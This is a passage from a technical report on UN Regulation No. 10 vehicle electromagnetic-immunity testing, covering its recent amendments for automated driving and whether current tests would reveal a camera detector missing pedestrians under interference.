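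| D | Recovers only after someone resets it, for example by switching it off and on | Only for functions that the Regulation does not protect |
| E | Needs repair or replacement | Nowhere |

A camera that went blank during a pulse and then recovered by itself would be in class C. For some pulses, class C is enough for approval, even if the camera serves a safety function. ISO 11451 and ISO 11452 use a similar scale, numbered I to IV, that has no separate step for class B.

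The ISO standards describe how to test and how to classify the result, but they don't set a pass mark. For parts that a carmaker buys, the carmaker and supplier agree on the field strength and the acceptable class. For UN approval, the Regulation sets the field strength and allows no degradation of protected functions in a radio field, but the manufacturer and the technical service write the detailed criteria into the test plan. For a detector, they would have to decide whether degradation means a lower confidence score, one missed frame or a missed person.

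### What UN Regulation No. 10 protects

The Regulation calls the functions it protects "immunity-related functions". They include those that:

- control the vehicle directly, such as the engine, brakes and steering, or affect what the driver can see;
- protect the occupants and other road users, such as airbags and emergency calls;
- could confuse people if they went wrong, such as indicators, brake lights and warning lamps;
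- carry the data that other protected functions need;
- record data required by law, such as the distance travelled.

This list has grown with the technology. MLIT's *Regulation No. 10*, the Japanese transport ministry's bilingual copy of an older version, doesn't mention blind spot systems, cameras that replace mirrors or emergency calls. The 2019 version includes them and states that the list is not exhaustive and must keep up with technical change. It doesn't name pedestrian detection, but automatic emergency braking fits the definition on both counts because it operates the brakes and protects other road users.

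A component without any protected function needs no radio immunity test, so a manufacturer's declaration is enough to sell an ordinary dashcam for use in cars. If a company used that dashcam's picture to detect people, the declaration would not be evidence that detection works under interference.

For the vehicle test, the Regulation sets minimum conditions and failure criteria. In the 50 km/h mode, they include the following:

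| Function | State during the test | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 50 km/h, with cruise control on if fitted | Changes by more than 10% |
| Headlights | Dipped beam on | Go out |
| Windscreen wipers | Full speed | Stop completely |
| Direction indicator | On | Flashes much too fast or too slowly |
| Airbags | Ready | Inflate |
| Horn | Off | Sounds |

A separate braking mode normally includes pressing the brake pedal, but the anti-lock brakes do not have to activate. The vehicle fails if the brake lights stay off, if a brake warning comes on and braking is impaired, or if the brakes engage when they shouldn't.

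These criteria suit functions with a simple correct state, such as a headlight being on or off, which a video camera in the chamber is enough to check. None of them concerns whether the vehicle detects a person. The manufacturer and technical service must agree how to test other systems that affect protected functions, so two manufacturers may test the same kind of emergency braking differently. If a system needed for direct control won't run in the chamber, the manufacturer can submit other evidence that it meets the requirements.

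A manufacturer can get a vehicle approved in two ways. It can have the whole vehicle tested, in which case the components need no separate tests. Or it can show that all the relevant components are already approved and that it has installed them as their approvals require. The finished vehicle then doesn't have to be tested in a chamber. An approved vehicle may therefore have passed a test of the whole chain from camera to brakes, or only tests of the separate parts.

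### The 07 series, in force since June 2025

The UN updates its vehicle rules through numbered series of amendments, with smaller supplements in between. The 2019 text belongs to the 06 series. In November 2024 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that adopts these rules, approved the 07 series. Of the 52 parties that apply the Regulation, 37 were present and all voted in favour, according to *Proposal for a 07 series of amendments* (2024) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The new series applies from 12 June 2025, according to *New Series 07 of Amendments to UN R10 Regulation on Electromagnetic Compatibility* (2025) by the testing company Applus+ IDIADA.

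The main change is a wider frequency range. Immunity tests now extend to 6 GHz to make vehicles robust against current mobile services, according to the Council of the European Union's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024). The old 2 GHz limit excluded many 4G and 5G networks and all Wi-Fi, so a vehicle could pass without being tested at the frequencies its passengers' phones used. The new limit is still far below the roughly 77 GHz at which automotive radars work.

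The 07 series also lets laboratories test components in a reverberation chamber. This is a metal room without absorbing walls, where a large rotating paddle keeps changing the pattern of reflections so that waves reach the component from many directions. Some of the energy should therefore reach a gap in a camera housing that a single antenna might miss because it faces a different side. The series also clarifies how many steady operating conditions of the drive system the test plan has to include.

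Many new cars will have approvals based on the 2 GHz limit for several more years, because the change is being phased in. GlobalAutoRegs' *Discussion of 07 series transitional provisions* describes a transition that lasts until 1 September 2029. After that, countries may refuse new approvals under the older series, but they must keep accepting earlier ones for vehicles and parts that the changes don't affect. A buyer can identify the series from the first two digits of the approval number.

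The 07 series matters sooner for some automated vehicles. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed without constant driver supervision. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Supplement 3 to the 01 series of amendments* (2024) describes an amendment under which magnetic or electrical fields must not impair such a system. Manufacturers show this by meeting the 07 series, or a later one, of Regulation No. 10, subject to its transition periods. Evidence of the system's immunity therefore depends on how well the general EMC test exercises that system.

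### Supplement 3 and automated driving

An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task while it is active. The 50 km/h and braking modes were designed around a human driver, so they fit poorly when software decides when to brake or when a vehicle has no pedals. The 07 series only partly addressed this problem. For example, it lacked failure criteria for the ADS in the braking mode until Supplement 1 added them (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for a Supplement 1 to the 07 series of amendments*, 2025).

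In June 2026, the World Forum adopted Supplement 3, which makes much broader changes. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 3 to the 07 series of amendments* (2026) summarises them paragraph by paragraph. The Regulation will cover conventional vehicles with an ADS, as well as two new categories of vehicle, X and Y, which have an ADS and may lack a driver's compartment and manual controls. The presence of an ADS will help to define a vehicle type, so a manufacturer should no longer be able to treat versions with and without one as essentially the same. ADS functions will be among the protected functions. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement to the 07 series of amendments* (2026), which describes a draft from April, includes the performance of the ADS's sensors among them.

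The supplement adds an "Active ADS Mode" to the 50 km/h and braking modes. In the April draft, this mode was for vehicles whose automated driving system (ADS) is driving during the test. The failure criteria include requirements for the ADS's operational state, so a system that shut down when the field came on would presumably fail. But an ADS can stay operational while missing a pedestrian, so the value of the new mode will depend on what else the criteria require.

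The supplement also introduces the term "ADS test configuration" for how the system is set up in the test. The setup matters because an ADS may not start in a chamber, where satellite positioning doesn't work, the LiDAR measures walls a few metres away, and the motion sensors register no movement while the wheels turn at 50 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a revised Supplement to the 07 series of amendments* (2026), on another April draft, describes the basic rule that the ADS must be operational during the test. If it can't function in the laboratory, the manufacturer may use alternative methods with the approval authority's agreement.

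The adopted version still provides for alternative methods and for testing the immunity of components. It also allows the manufacturer to submit evidence for systems that won't operate under the specified conditions. An approval under Supplement 3 therefore doesn't prove that the ADS was driving while the laboratory applied the field. The test report should show which method the laboratory used, and anyone assessing an automated vehicle should ask for the report.

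Supplement 3 will probably take effect around January 2027. UN amendments normally enter into force about six months after the UN formally notifies the countries that apply them. GlobalAutoRegs' *Status and entry-into-force of UN Regulation proposals* (2026) lists a provisional date of 2 October for those adopted in March 2026, and a similar interval from late June would end in mid-January. Vehicles approved before Supplement 3 takes effect will not have been tested in the Active ADS Mode under this Regulation, although some manufacturers may have run similar tests.

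### The 08 series

An expert group on EMC is already preparing the 08 series. In May 2026 it postponed submission to 2027 or 2028 so it could integrate the test modes for automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Report of the 52nd (May 2026) session* (2026). It also reviewed proposals on steering systems with no mechanical link to the wheels, and concluded that most of the proposals before it needed more work.

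According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group met on 7 September 2026 and discussed how to test blind spot detection, how to run tests with an active driving system, the quality of test reports and a minimum dwell time. The agenda for 2 and 3 December included a roadmap for the 08 series and a committee to edit the vehicle test procedure and the list of protected functions. The group also planned to discuss a consolidated text of the 07 series with all three supplements.

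The group won't submit the 08 series before 2027, and the 07 series took seven months to enter into force after adoption, so the 08 series requirements are unlikely to apply before 2028. A transition period would probably follow. Until then, laboratories will test automated vehicles under the 07 series and its supplements, which leave much of the detail to each test plan.

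## Whether immunity tests would reveal a missed person

An immunity test can reveal a missed pedestrian only if the laboratory puts a person, or a convincing picture of one, in front of the sensor and checks whether the vehicle detects them. UN Regulation No. 10 doesn't expressly require either step. A manufacturer can write both into its test plan, so whether an approval provides any evidence about missed people may depend on that plan.

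| Part of the test | Usual practice | Would a missed person show up? |
|---|---|---|
| Scene in front of the sensor | Chamber wall, test pattern or traffic signs | No, because there is nobody to miss |
| What the laboratory monitors | Dashboard, brakes and fault codes | Only if the miss changes one of these |
| Pass criterion | No degradation of protected functions | Only if the test plan counts a missed person as degradation |
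| Dwell time | At least one second at each frequency | A lasting miss would, but an occasional one might not |
| Disturbance | One radio frequency at a time | Only if that kind of disturbance causes the miss |
| Software | The version in the test vehicle, or special test software | Not if the weakness arrives with a later version |
| Cables | New, and short in bench tests | Not if the miss depends on wear or length |

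### A pedestrian in the test chamber

An immunity test in an empty chamber can reveal false detections but not missed people. Suppose a laboratory runs a car on rollers at 50 km/h with automatic emergency braking switched on and nothing in front of the camera, and counts a change in speed of more than 10% as a failure. If interference makes the detector report a person who isn't there, the car may brake hard enough to fail. Interference that would have hidden a real person doesn't change the car's speed, because no one is there to detect. Yet missed people were by far the more common error in the street photographs that Zhang and colleagues took under interference.

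A projector can show pedestrians as easily as speed limit signs, but whether the test reveals a missed pedestrian depends on what the laboratory records. If interference makes the detector miss a projected pedestrian for the first ten frames, the car still brakes, but a third of a second late. Staff watching the wheels on video would probably record a pass, although on the road the car would have travelled an extra 4.6 metres. Braking also ends the trial, so watching the wheels gives one result per approach, whereas logging the detector's output gives one per frame.

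Jia, Li and Li (2018), in *Research on the Radiated Immunity Test Methods of ADAS Functions*, used a target simulator and a virtual driving scene to activate automatic emergency braking, cruise control and lane warnings in a test chamber. The choice of people used in a test also matters, because a system under interference first stops detecting those who are hardest to detect.

Even a well-designed test can overlook a missed person if its pass criterion is too loose. Read strictly, a ban on degradation would count it as a failure whenever the car missed a person it should have braked for. But a test plan could instead require only that "emergency braking remains available", and a car could then pass because its dashboard icon stayed unchanged, even if it had missed someone.

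### Grading the picture by eye

In a bench test, engineers can look at the camera's picture directly. *Classification of electromagnetic interference induced image noise in an analog video link* (Purcell and Eising, 2022) reports that technicians had graded such pictures by eye, so two technicians could grade the same camera differently. Purcell and Eising trained neural networks to do the grading instead, using frames from tests that induced current in the cable of an analogue camera link.

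The link carried a fixed pattern of colour bars instead of a scene, which isolated the noise that the link added. Camera pictures from a test chamber are usually dark, which makes noise hard to tell from content. Purcell and Eising sorted the frames into five grades, from no visible noise to complete loss of the picture. The smallest of their four networks did best, grading 99% of 500 test images correctly. In all six of its errors, it rated high noise as medium. Purcell and Eising don't say whether the training and test images came from separate recordings, and near-identical frames in both sets would inflate the measured accuracy.

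Consistent grades make it easier to compare two cameras, but they measure what a human viewer would notice. Purcell and Eising chose this standard deliberately, rejecting a common pixel-by-pixel measure because it also counts differences too small to see. That makes sense for a reversing display, which a driver watches. But a detector may miss a distant pedestrian in a picture with a good grade and still find a nearby one in a picture with a poor grade. Colour bars contain no people, so a test that uses them can't show whether a detector would miss someone.

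The networks also graded greyscale images that had been reduced from 1,280 to 227 pixels wide. A disturbance 10 pixels wide in the original, enough to cover a distant pedestrian, would be less than 2 pixels wide in the reduced image. Greyscale suited this link because interference affected brightness and colour equally. In digital cameras, however, lost rows of pixels cause purple stripes, and greyscale would remove much of the evidence of these stripes.

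### Two seconds at each frequency

Suppose a laboratory does log detections. It holds each frequency for two seconds, the camera takes 30 frames a second, and the detector finds the pedestrian in all 60 frames. If the true miss rate is *p* and the frames are independent, the probability of seeing no misses is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

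*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The true rate may be zero, but the test can't rule out a rate of almost 5%. The table shows how long it takes to establish a tighter limit, using the earlier example of 120 test frequencies.

| Frames without a miss | Time at each frequency | Upper limit on the miss rate | Time for 120 frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 second | 9.5% | 2 minutes |
| 60 | 2 seconds | 4.9% | 4 minutes |
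| 300 | 10 seconds | 1.0% | 20 minutes |
| About 3,000 | 100 seconds | 0.1% | 3 hours 20 minutes |

A short test is good at finding gross failures. If interference hides the pedestrian for as long as it lasts, the detector will miss the pedestrian in all 60 frames. Intermittent failures are harder to find, because a detector that misses 1% of frames has a 55% chance of getting through 60 frames without a miss. Scattered misses at that rate would rarely disrupt tracking, so the low limits matter most when misses occur in consecutive frames.

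Neighbouring frames are not independent. If conditions change meaningfully only once every 20 frames, the 60 frames amount to three independent observations, and the upper limit on the miss rate rises from 4.9% to 63%. Reducing it to 0.1% would take about 33 minutes at each frequency. With a still picture on the screen, most of that time would be wasted, because the detector would be processing the same person in the same pose throughout. A video of many different people gives more information per second.

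Pooling the frames from all frequencies doesn't solve the problem, because it only bounds the average miss rate. If the detector missed nobody in 7,200 frames across 120 frequencies, that average would be below about 0.04%, again assuming independence. But electronics often fail in narrow frequency bands, so the miss rate in one band could be much higher.

Recording confidence scores helps much more. In an invented example, a pedestrian normally scores 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between frames, and the score falls to 0.70 in the test field. The detection threshold is 0.50, so the detector still misses nobody. But the drop is about 15 times the standard error of a 60-frame average. Even if the 60 frames carry only as much information as three independent ones, the drop is more than three times the standard error. The laboratory would have found a weakness that could hide someone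 who normally scores 0.58.

### New cables and one disturbance at a time

Bench tests use short, new cables. According to Electronic Design's *EMC Testing* (2024), the ISO method for exposing components to an antenna's field limits the test cable to 2 metres, while modern car designs need links of 10 to 15 metres. A longer cable weakens the signal, so the same noise is more likely to cause errors. The article also reports that in tests by Huber Automotive, aged or stressed cables let in 20 to 30 decibels more noise than new ones, or roughly 10 to 30 times the voltage.

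If noise rises in proportion to the field, a cable that lets in 10 times as much noise as a new one would pick up as much at 10 volts per metre as the new one does at 100. A camera with a comfortable margin when new could then fail below the approval level of 30 volts per metre. The article's author is the chief technology officer of Valens, which sells chips for such links and stands to gain from stricter tests, and doesn't say how Huber aged the cables or how many it tested. The author also concedes that ageing hasn't been a serious problem so far, because most camera links on the road run at fairly low data rates and have plenty of margin. But the deformed cables in the Japanese Land Rover recall show that wear can let noise into a camera's picture.

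Sterniczuk, Zaklika and Kozłowski (2024), in *Identification Tests of Modern Vehicles’ Electromagnetic Environment*, point out that mandatory automotive EMC tests take place only once, before a product goes on sale. The laboratory doesn't add heat or vibration while it applies the electromagnetic field. They recommend further checks after a period of use, for example during periodic vehicle inspections.

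They also tested 43 samples of accessories that drivers plug into their cars, such as phone chargers, FM transmitters and heating fans. About 20% failed the emission tests. The researchers conclude that sources inside a vehicle pose a greater threat of accidental interference than those outside. They didn't test whether any accessory disturbed a camera, but the finding matters when choosing the disturbance for an immunity test. The vehicle test applies one frequency at a time from an external antenna, while a faulty charger may emit over a wide range of frequencies, a few centimetres from a cable. Tests that induce current directly in the cable resemble this more closely, though they also use one frequency at a time.

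### The September 2026 proposal for automated driving

Supplement 3 to the Regulation introduces an Active ADS Mode for automated driving systems (ADS) but leaves laboratories to work out how to keep an ADS running in a chamber. In September 2026 the UN's expert group on EMC discussed a proposal on this, EMC-54-03, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises in *Proposal for Conducting the ADS Active Test Specified in Annex 6*. Under the proposed definition, representative ADS functions keep running using sensors whose inputs the laboratory can simulate. Staff may activate the system with test equipment or by modifying the software in its control units.

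The proposal also offers alternatives for systems that can't be activated in this way. They differ greatly in what they could reveal:

| Method | Could it reveal a missed person? |
|---|---|
| ADS active, with simulated sensor inputs | Yes, if the inputs include people and the laboratory logs detections |
| Results from earlier component or subsystem tests | Only if those tests covered the detection of people |
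| ADS not active, vehicle driving steadily | Very unlikely |
| Simulated sensor outputs, from recorded or representative driving | Yes for faults in the computer, but not for faults in a sensor whose output the simulation replaces |

When the ADS is not active, the laboratory checks that the field causes no communication errors and that no control unit malfunctions, freezes or shuts down. It also checks for malfunctions of the ADS as a whole, using warning indicators and diagnostic functions.

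A vehicle could meet these criteria while failing to detect a pedestrian. If interference destroys some rows of an image, the receiver may close the gap and mark the image as complete, as Jiang and colleagues found with a hobby camera. The detector could then process the image on time but leave the pedestrian out of its list of objects. The list would reach the planner in a correctly formed message with a valid checksum, so that step would produce no communication error. The video would not freeze, and every control unit would keep running.

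The criteria for communication errors and "ADS system malfunction" could narrow this gap. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the receiver logged errors when rows were damaged, so a laboratory would notice the damage if it read the camera link's error counters and counted those errors as communication errors. "ADS system malfunction" is broad enough to include a missed person if the test plan defines it that way, but a laboratory can hardly apply that criterion while the ADS is inactive and nobody is in front of the camera.

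The wording may still change. GlobalAutoRegs' *Electromagnetic Compatibility* (2026) says that several proposals discussed at the September meeting needed further investigation and revision before the group met again in December. It also says the group plans a demonstration on automated driving systems in Tokyo in November 2027.

### Criticism from the European Commission and the Netherlands

In a June 2026 paper, the European Commission argued that the current interpretation of UN R10 does not guarantee safety or environmental protection under real road conditions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Toward a better fit-for-purpose and up-to-date UN R10* (2026). The Commission wants laboratories to measure emissions from four sides of the vehicle instead of two, to test under normal driving conditions, and to agree on driving cycles and on how to handle brief disturbances. More realistic driving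 might activate more of the vehicle's functions, but none of these changes would require a person to be in front of the vehicle's camera during the test.

The Netherlands has concentrated on how laboratories test complex systems. In May 2026 it asked for clear procedures for testing driver assistance and electronically controlled steering and braking, partly because the current rules treat manufacturers unequally, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A second Dutch paper, submitted in June and summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R10* (2026), proposes a separate part of the Regulation for automated driving and for steering without a mechanical link to the wheels. It would also require durable shielding, which rules out loose parts such as separate ferrite blocks (magnetic pieces that suppress interference on a cable), and require test reports to include the critical details.

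The Dutch demand on dwell time is the most relevant to missed people. It would require laboratories to apply each frequency for long enough to observe every failure that the manufacturer and the technical service have agreed to look for. If they agreed that missing a pedestrian in ten consecutive frames was a failure, the laboratory would have to allow enough time for such a run to occur, not just for a warning lamp to light up. But if the test plan contains no criterion for detecting people, the laboratory would still observe only the dashboard, however long the dwell time.

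### Testing each component inside the vehicle

Stellantis and IRSEEM propose to avoid staging traffic altogether. In *Methodology to Validate the Radiated Immunity of Sophisticated Automotive Autonomous Systems*, their engineers leave every component in its normal place in the vehicle, with its normal cables, but load special test software. For a chain that runs from a sensor through a control unit to an actuator such as a brake, the test has three steps:

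1. The control unit sends known data to the diagnostic connection, and the laboratory checks that they arrive unchanged.
2. The control unit passes the sensor's data straight to the diagnostic connection. The laboratory stimulates the sensor in a known way and checks both the data and the delay.
3. The control unit sends known commands to the actuator, and the laboratory checks the response.

Each component needs only one such test, however many functions use it, and the laboratory doesn't have to give the sensors matching scenes. Step 2 also improves camera testing, because the laboratory examines the sensor's own data instead of a dashboard.

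The engineers tried the method on a sensor, a control unit and an actuator that they had built from single-board computers. None of these components included a camera or a neural network. They withstood the test field, so the engineers added wire loops to the sensor and the actuator to make them fail. The engineers then compared the field strengths at which faults appeared with the test software and with the ordinary software. Inside a vehicle, the two sets of results differed by at most 2.3 decibels, which is within the measurement uncertainty of 2.38 decibels (about 32% in field strength). The engineers think part of the difference may be due to an operator missing some errors while watching a screen.

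The method assumes that test software can stand in for any other software if it activates all the chips in a component. The engineers argue that if the final software filters out errors, test software without the filter represents the worst case. This is reasonable for a program that passes on a speed or a temperature, since a wrong value is an error however it is used later.

This assumption is less secure for a neural network, because the effect of an error depends on the content of the picture. A detector can amplify errors, whereas the filter argument assumes that the final software can only reduce them. A few altered pixels may push a pedestrian's score below the confidence threshold. Zhang and colleagues also found with their street photographs that the same damage affects different networks differently.

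Camera pictures vary slightly from frame to frame even without interference, so the laboratory has to allow some difference from the undisturbed picture. Unless someone has tested the particular network, the laboratory can only guess how much difference the network can tolerate. A pass would be valid for every network only if the laboratory required a perfect copy, because each network would then receive exactly the same data as it would without interference.

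Activating every chip may not be enough either. A large neural network keeps the processor and memory busy and can draw more current than a simple test program, which may leave less margin for disturbances. Test software would have to reproduce that load. Carmakers also buy many components as sealed units whose software they can't change, so they would need their suppliers' cooperation to use this method.

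### The case for the present tests

Test engineers have good reasons not to judge immunity by whether a car recognises pedestrians. EMC tests are meant to check how a vehicle copes with its ordinary surroundings, not whether it recognises people. In an older version of the Regulation, UNECE, the UN commission that publishes it, lists signals from radio transmitters among the disturbances a vehicle must withstand. Other tests check whether emergency braking works for pedestrians, and those results should still hold if a radio field doesn't change the data.

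This argument is strongest for digital camera links. If a link delivers every bit correctly at 100 volts per metre, the detector will receive an accurate copy at 30 volts per metre, whichever version of the software is running. Counting wrong bits also largely avoids the problem of small samples. In two seconds, a link that carries a billion bits a second provides two billion observations, while the detector provides 60 frames. Finding no wrong bits in that time is therefore better evidence about the link than finding no missed pedestrians.

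Hardware margins do not protect against errors that arise before the data are digitised, such as those in the CCD camera experiments. The argument also assumes that someone reads the link's error counters, which doesn't happen in a test that monitors only the dashboard and the brakes.

Measuring a miss rate also raises serious practical problems. It would be difficult to give every sensor a matching scene, and the result would depend on the detector, the choice of people and the brightness of the screen, so two laboratories could reach different verdicts on the same car. In May 2026 OICA, the international organisation of vehicle manufacturers, objected to the Commission's ideas. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it said that emissions measurements from four sides and under variable driving conditions would be hard to reproduce, and asked regulators to wait for validated international standards.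 A poorly specified pedestrian test would be open to the same objection.

OICA also disputes some of the evidence for stricter rules. The Dutch delegation had cited a 2018 level-crossing accident involving the Stint, a small electric vehicle used to transport children. According to GlobalAutoRegs, OICA replied that official investigations had ruled out electromagnetic interference as a cause and that the drive system had withstood 40 volts per metre. If that account is right, the accident can't justify wider immunity tests. The dispute concerned a drive system, so it has no bearing on whether a camera would miss a person.

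### What a better-suited test would add

A laboratory could keep the present chamber procedure but change the videos it projects and the data it records. The videos would show people of different heights, at different distances and in different clothing, including some whom the detector barely detects without interference. At each frequency, the laboratory would save the camera's raw data, the detector's list of objects and the confidence scores, and compare them with those recorded for the same video without the field.

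The pass criterion would need at least two figures: the share of previously detected people whom the detector loses, and the longest run of frames in which it misses someone. The limit on the second can be based on braking distance. If a car travelling at 50 km/h could brake 2 metres later and still stop before hitting a pedestrian, the detector can miss that pedestrian for four frames at 30 frames a second, but not five. A criterion for a slow delivery robot could allow more missed frames.

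Engineers could do most of the work outside the chamber. They would extract the damage from the raw recordings, such as which rows disappeared and how pixel values changed, and apply it to thousands of street scenes where every pedestrian's position is known. They would then run the vehicle's own detector and tracker on these scenes. Testing 3,000 varied scenes for each frequency would take computing time instead of 100 seconds of chamber time, and the scenes would be much closer to independent observations than consecutive frames of one video.

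A two-second recording contains only 60 examples of the damage, so a rare fault may be missing from the replay however many scenes engineers process. Engineers also have to add the damage before the processor reconstructs the colours, and include the noise that Zhang and colleagues left out of their simulated stripes. For a vehicle that combines sensors, they would need simultaneous recordings from all of them, or they would miss disturbances that reach two sensors at once. They should therefore repeat a few of the worst cases physically in the chamber.

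Saved recordings would also make it practical to test new software. The Regulation's list of features that define a vehicle type does not include the detector version, so a manufacturer can replace the network without changing any listed feature. As long as the camera, cables and processor stay the same, engineers could run the new network on the saved recordings without booking a test chamber. A new processor, or a network that puts a much heavier load on the existing one, would still require a new immunity test.

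Regulators may not want to make such retests a condition of approval. A paper the Netherlands presented to the UN's group on AI in vehicles in October 2026 favours overseeing a system throughout its life. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this approach would avoid the need for product-specific AI test procedures and for re-approval of model updates. Manufacturers could still run a replay test before releasing an update, and fleet operators could ask for the miss rates of the old and new versions before installing it.

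## Rules for light, sound, deliberate interference and robots that detect people

Under UN Regulation No. 10, laboratories expose vehicles to radio energy and electrical pulses but not to sound or misleading light, and the regulation doesn't apply to robots. Other rules cover some of what it leaves out. Most require manufacturers to consider interference but set no limit on how many people a detector may miss. The main exception is the standard for safety scanners, which stop an industrial machine when someone comes close. Under that standard, laboratories check whether the scanners still detect a leg-sized object during interference.

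In the table, "named" means the rule mentions that kind of interference or requires a test for it. "Implied" means a general duty covers it if the manufacturer's analysis includes it. "Absent" means the rule does not cover it.

| Rule | Accidental radio energy | Accidental sound | Accidental light | Deliberate interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vehicles** | | | | |
| UN Regulation No. 10 | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent |
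| ISO 26262 | Named | Implied | Absent | Absent |
| ISO 21448 | Named | Implied | Named | Absent |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Implied |
| UN Regulation No. 155 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Named |
| UN Regulation No. 185 (draft) | At least implied | At least implied | At least implied | At least implied |
| **Robots and machinery** | | | | |
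| EU Machinery Regulation | Implied | Implied | Implied | Named |
| ISO 10218 | Named | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| IEC 61496 | Named | Vibration only | Named | Absent |
| IEC TS 62998 | Named | Implied | Named | Absent |
| IEC 61000-6-7 | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| **Any safety electronics** | | | | |
| IEC 61000-1-2 and IEEE 1848 | Named | Absent | Absent | Implied |
| IEC 61000-4-36 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Named, radio energy only |

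### One missing pedestrian, three possible causes

If a pedestrian disappears from a car's camera picture for two seconds, the cause determines which rules apply. ISO 26262 applies if radio energy got in through a worn cable, ISO 21448 if the sun was low, and the cybersecurity rules if someone aimed a light at the camera. The detector receives a damaged picture in all three cases, but a carmaker may assign each cause to a different team.

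ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) deals with faults in a vehicle's electronics. The carmaker rates each hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. The resulting level, from A to D, determines how rigorously engineers must design and test the parts involved. The standard lists electromagnetic interference as a possible cause of brief faults, so it covers image rows damaged by that interference. It does not cover a camera dazzled by the sun, because the camera has no fault.

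ISO 26262 also fits neural networks poorly. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) explain in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* that the standard assumes engineers can specify everything a part should do. Nobody can completely specify what a person looks like, and the nearest substitute is a set of training pictures.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers vehicles that become dangerous even though nothing has broken. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as glare or heavy rain, that expose a weakness in a sensor or detector, and they test the ones they know about. The standard's 2019 precursor listed electromagnetic interference from the surroundings as covered by both that document and ISO 26262, but Hoss and colleagues found that the precursor did not specify how to carry out perception tests. Carmakers also set their own acceptance criteria, so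 a limit on missed pedestrians near a strong transmitter exists only if the carmaker sets one.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles. It deals with errors in a neural network's output, so its general approach applies to a network that fails on a striped image, but it has no test for that case.

ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, which fall under ISO/SAE 21434 (2021). *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) identifies threat analysis and risk assessment as part of ISO/SAE 21434. Engineers list the ways someone could attack a system, then rate each attack by the harm it could do and the time, expertise and equipment it would take. The list can include attacks that don't involve software, such as sound aimed at a camera's stabiliser, but only if the engineers think of them.

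UN Regulation No. 155, in force since January 2021, makes this kind of analysis a condition of vehicle approval. An annex lists threats that manufacturers must consider, including the use of a magnet to falsify a gearbox sensor's readings, but the regulation does not mention deliberate interference with sensors that detect people. Its countermeasure for physical tampering is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which does little against light or radio energy from the roadside because the attacker doesn't need access to the vehicle.

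### The UN regulation on automated driving

The UN's World Forum voted for the first global rules on fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). These rules, UN Regulation No. 185, are still legally a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. It covers cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

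The regulation depends on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told the Forum that the regulation relies more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after sale than on strict pass/fail tests.

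A companion text, the Global Technical Regulation, takes the same approach for countries such as the United States that don't issue UN approvals. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes the regulation's rule that an automated driving system "shall detect and respond to objects and events" relevant to driving. The quoted wording makes no exception for interference, but Sidley notes that the regulation sets no quantitative performance requirements.

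Manufacturers must support their safety case with simulation, track tests and road tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Strong interference would rarely occur in these tests by chance, so a manufacturer would have to add it deliberately. A manufacturer that didn't could cite its approval under UN Regulation No. 10 instead. But if the immunity test had no person in front of the camera, the vehicle could have both approvals while its safety case contained no evidence on whether interference makes it miss people.

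A safety case can cover hazards that no standard test includes, and engineers can update it as they learn more, but it will omit any hazard nobody thought of. Monitoring after sale should reveal some omissions, though interference may be hard to recognise in the records. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would make manufacturers report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit. This may not cover a light aimed at a camera, which leaves every control unit working normally. The wider guidance on interpreting the new rules was also still in draft in 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026).

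Some older documents are more specific. According to Hoss and colleagues, the UN rules for automated lane keeping require the system to detect conditions that shorten its sensors' range. The rules also require laboratories to test the system with small targets, such as pedestrians, near the edges of the sensors' view. The version they reviewed of UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for safety cases, required manufacturers to state at least the rates of missed and false detections. A manufacturer following it would have to state how often its detector misses people, but not necessarily how often this happens under interference.

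Delivery robots have no UN vehicle category of their own. Experts reviewing the UN rules concluded that the robots might need one in future, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers most robots sold in the EU but not type-approved road vehicles. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Dealers may still sell machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the directive before then. Four requirements bear on interference:

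- External radiation must not interfere with a machine's operation.
- Control systems must withstand external influences, including reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties, as far as the circumstances and risks make this appropriate.
- Protective devices must remain fully effective or give a stop command.
- Autonomous mobile machines must either work in an enclosed, protected zone or carry devices that detect people and obstacles. The risk assessment may call for both.

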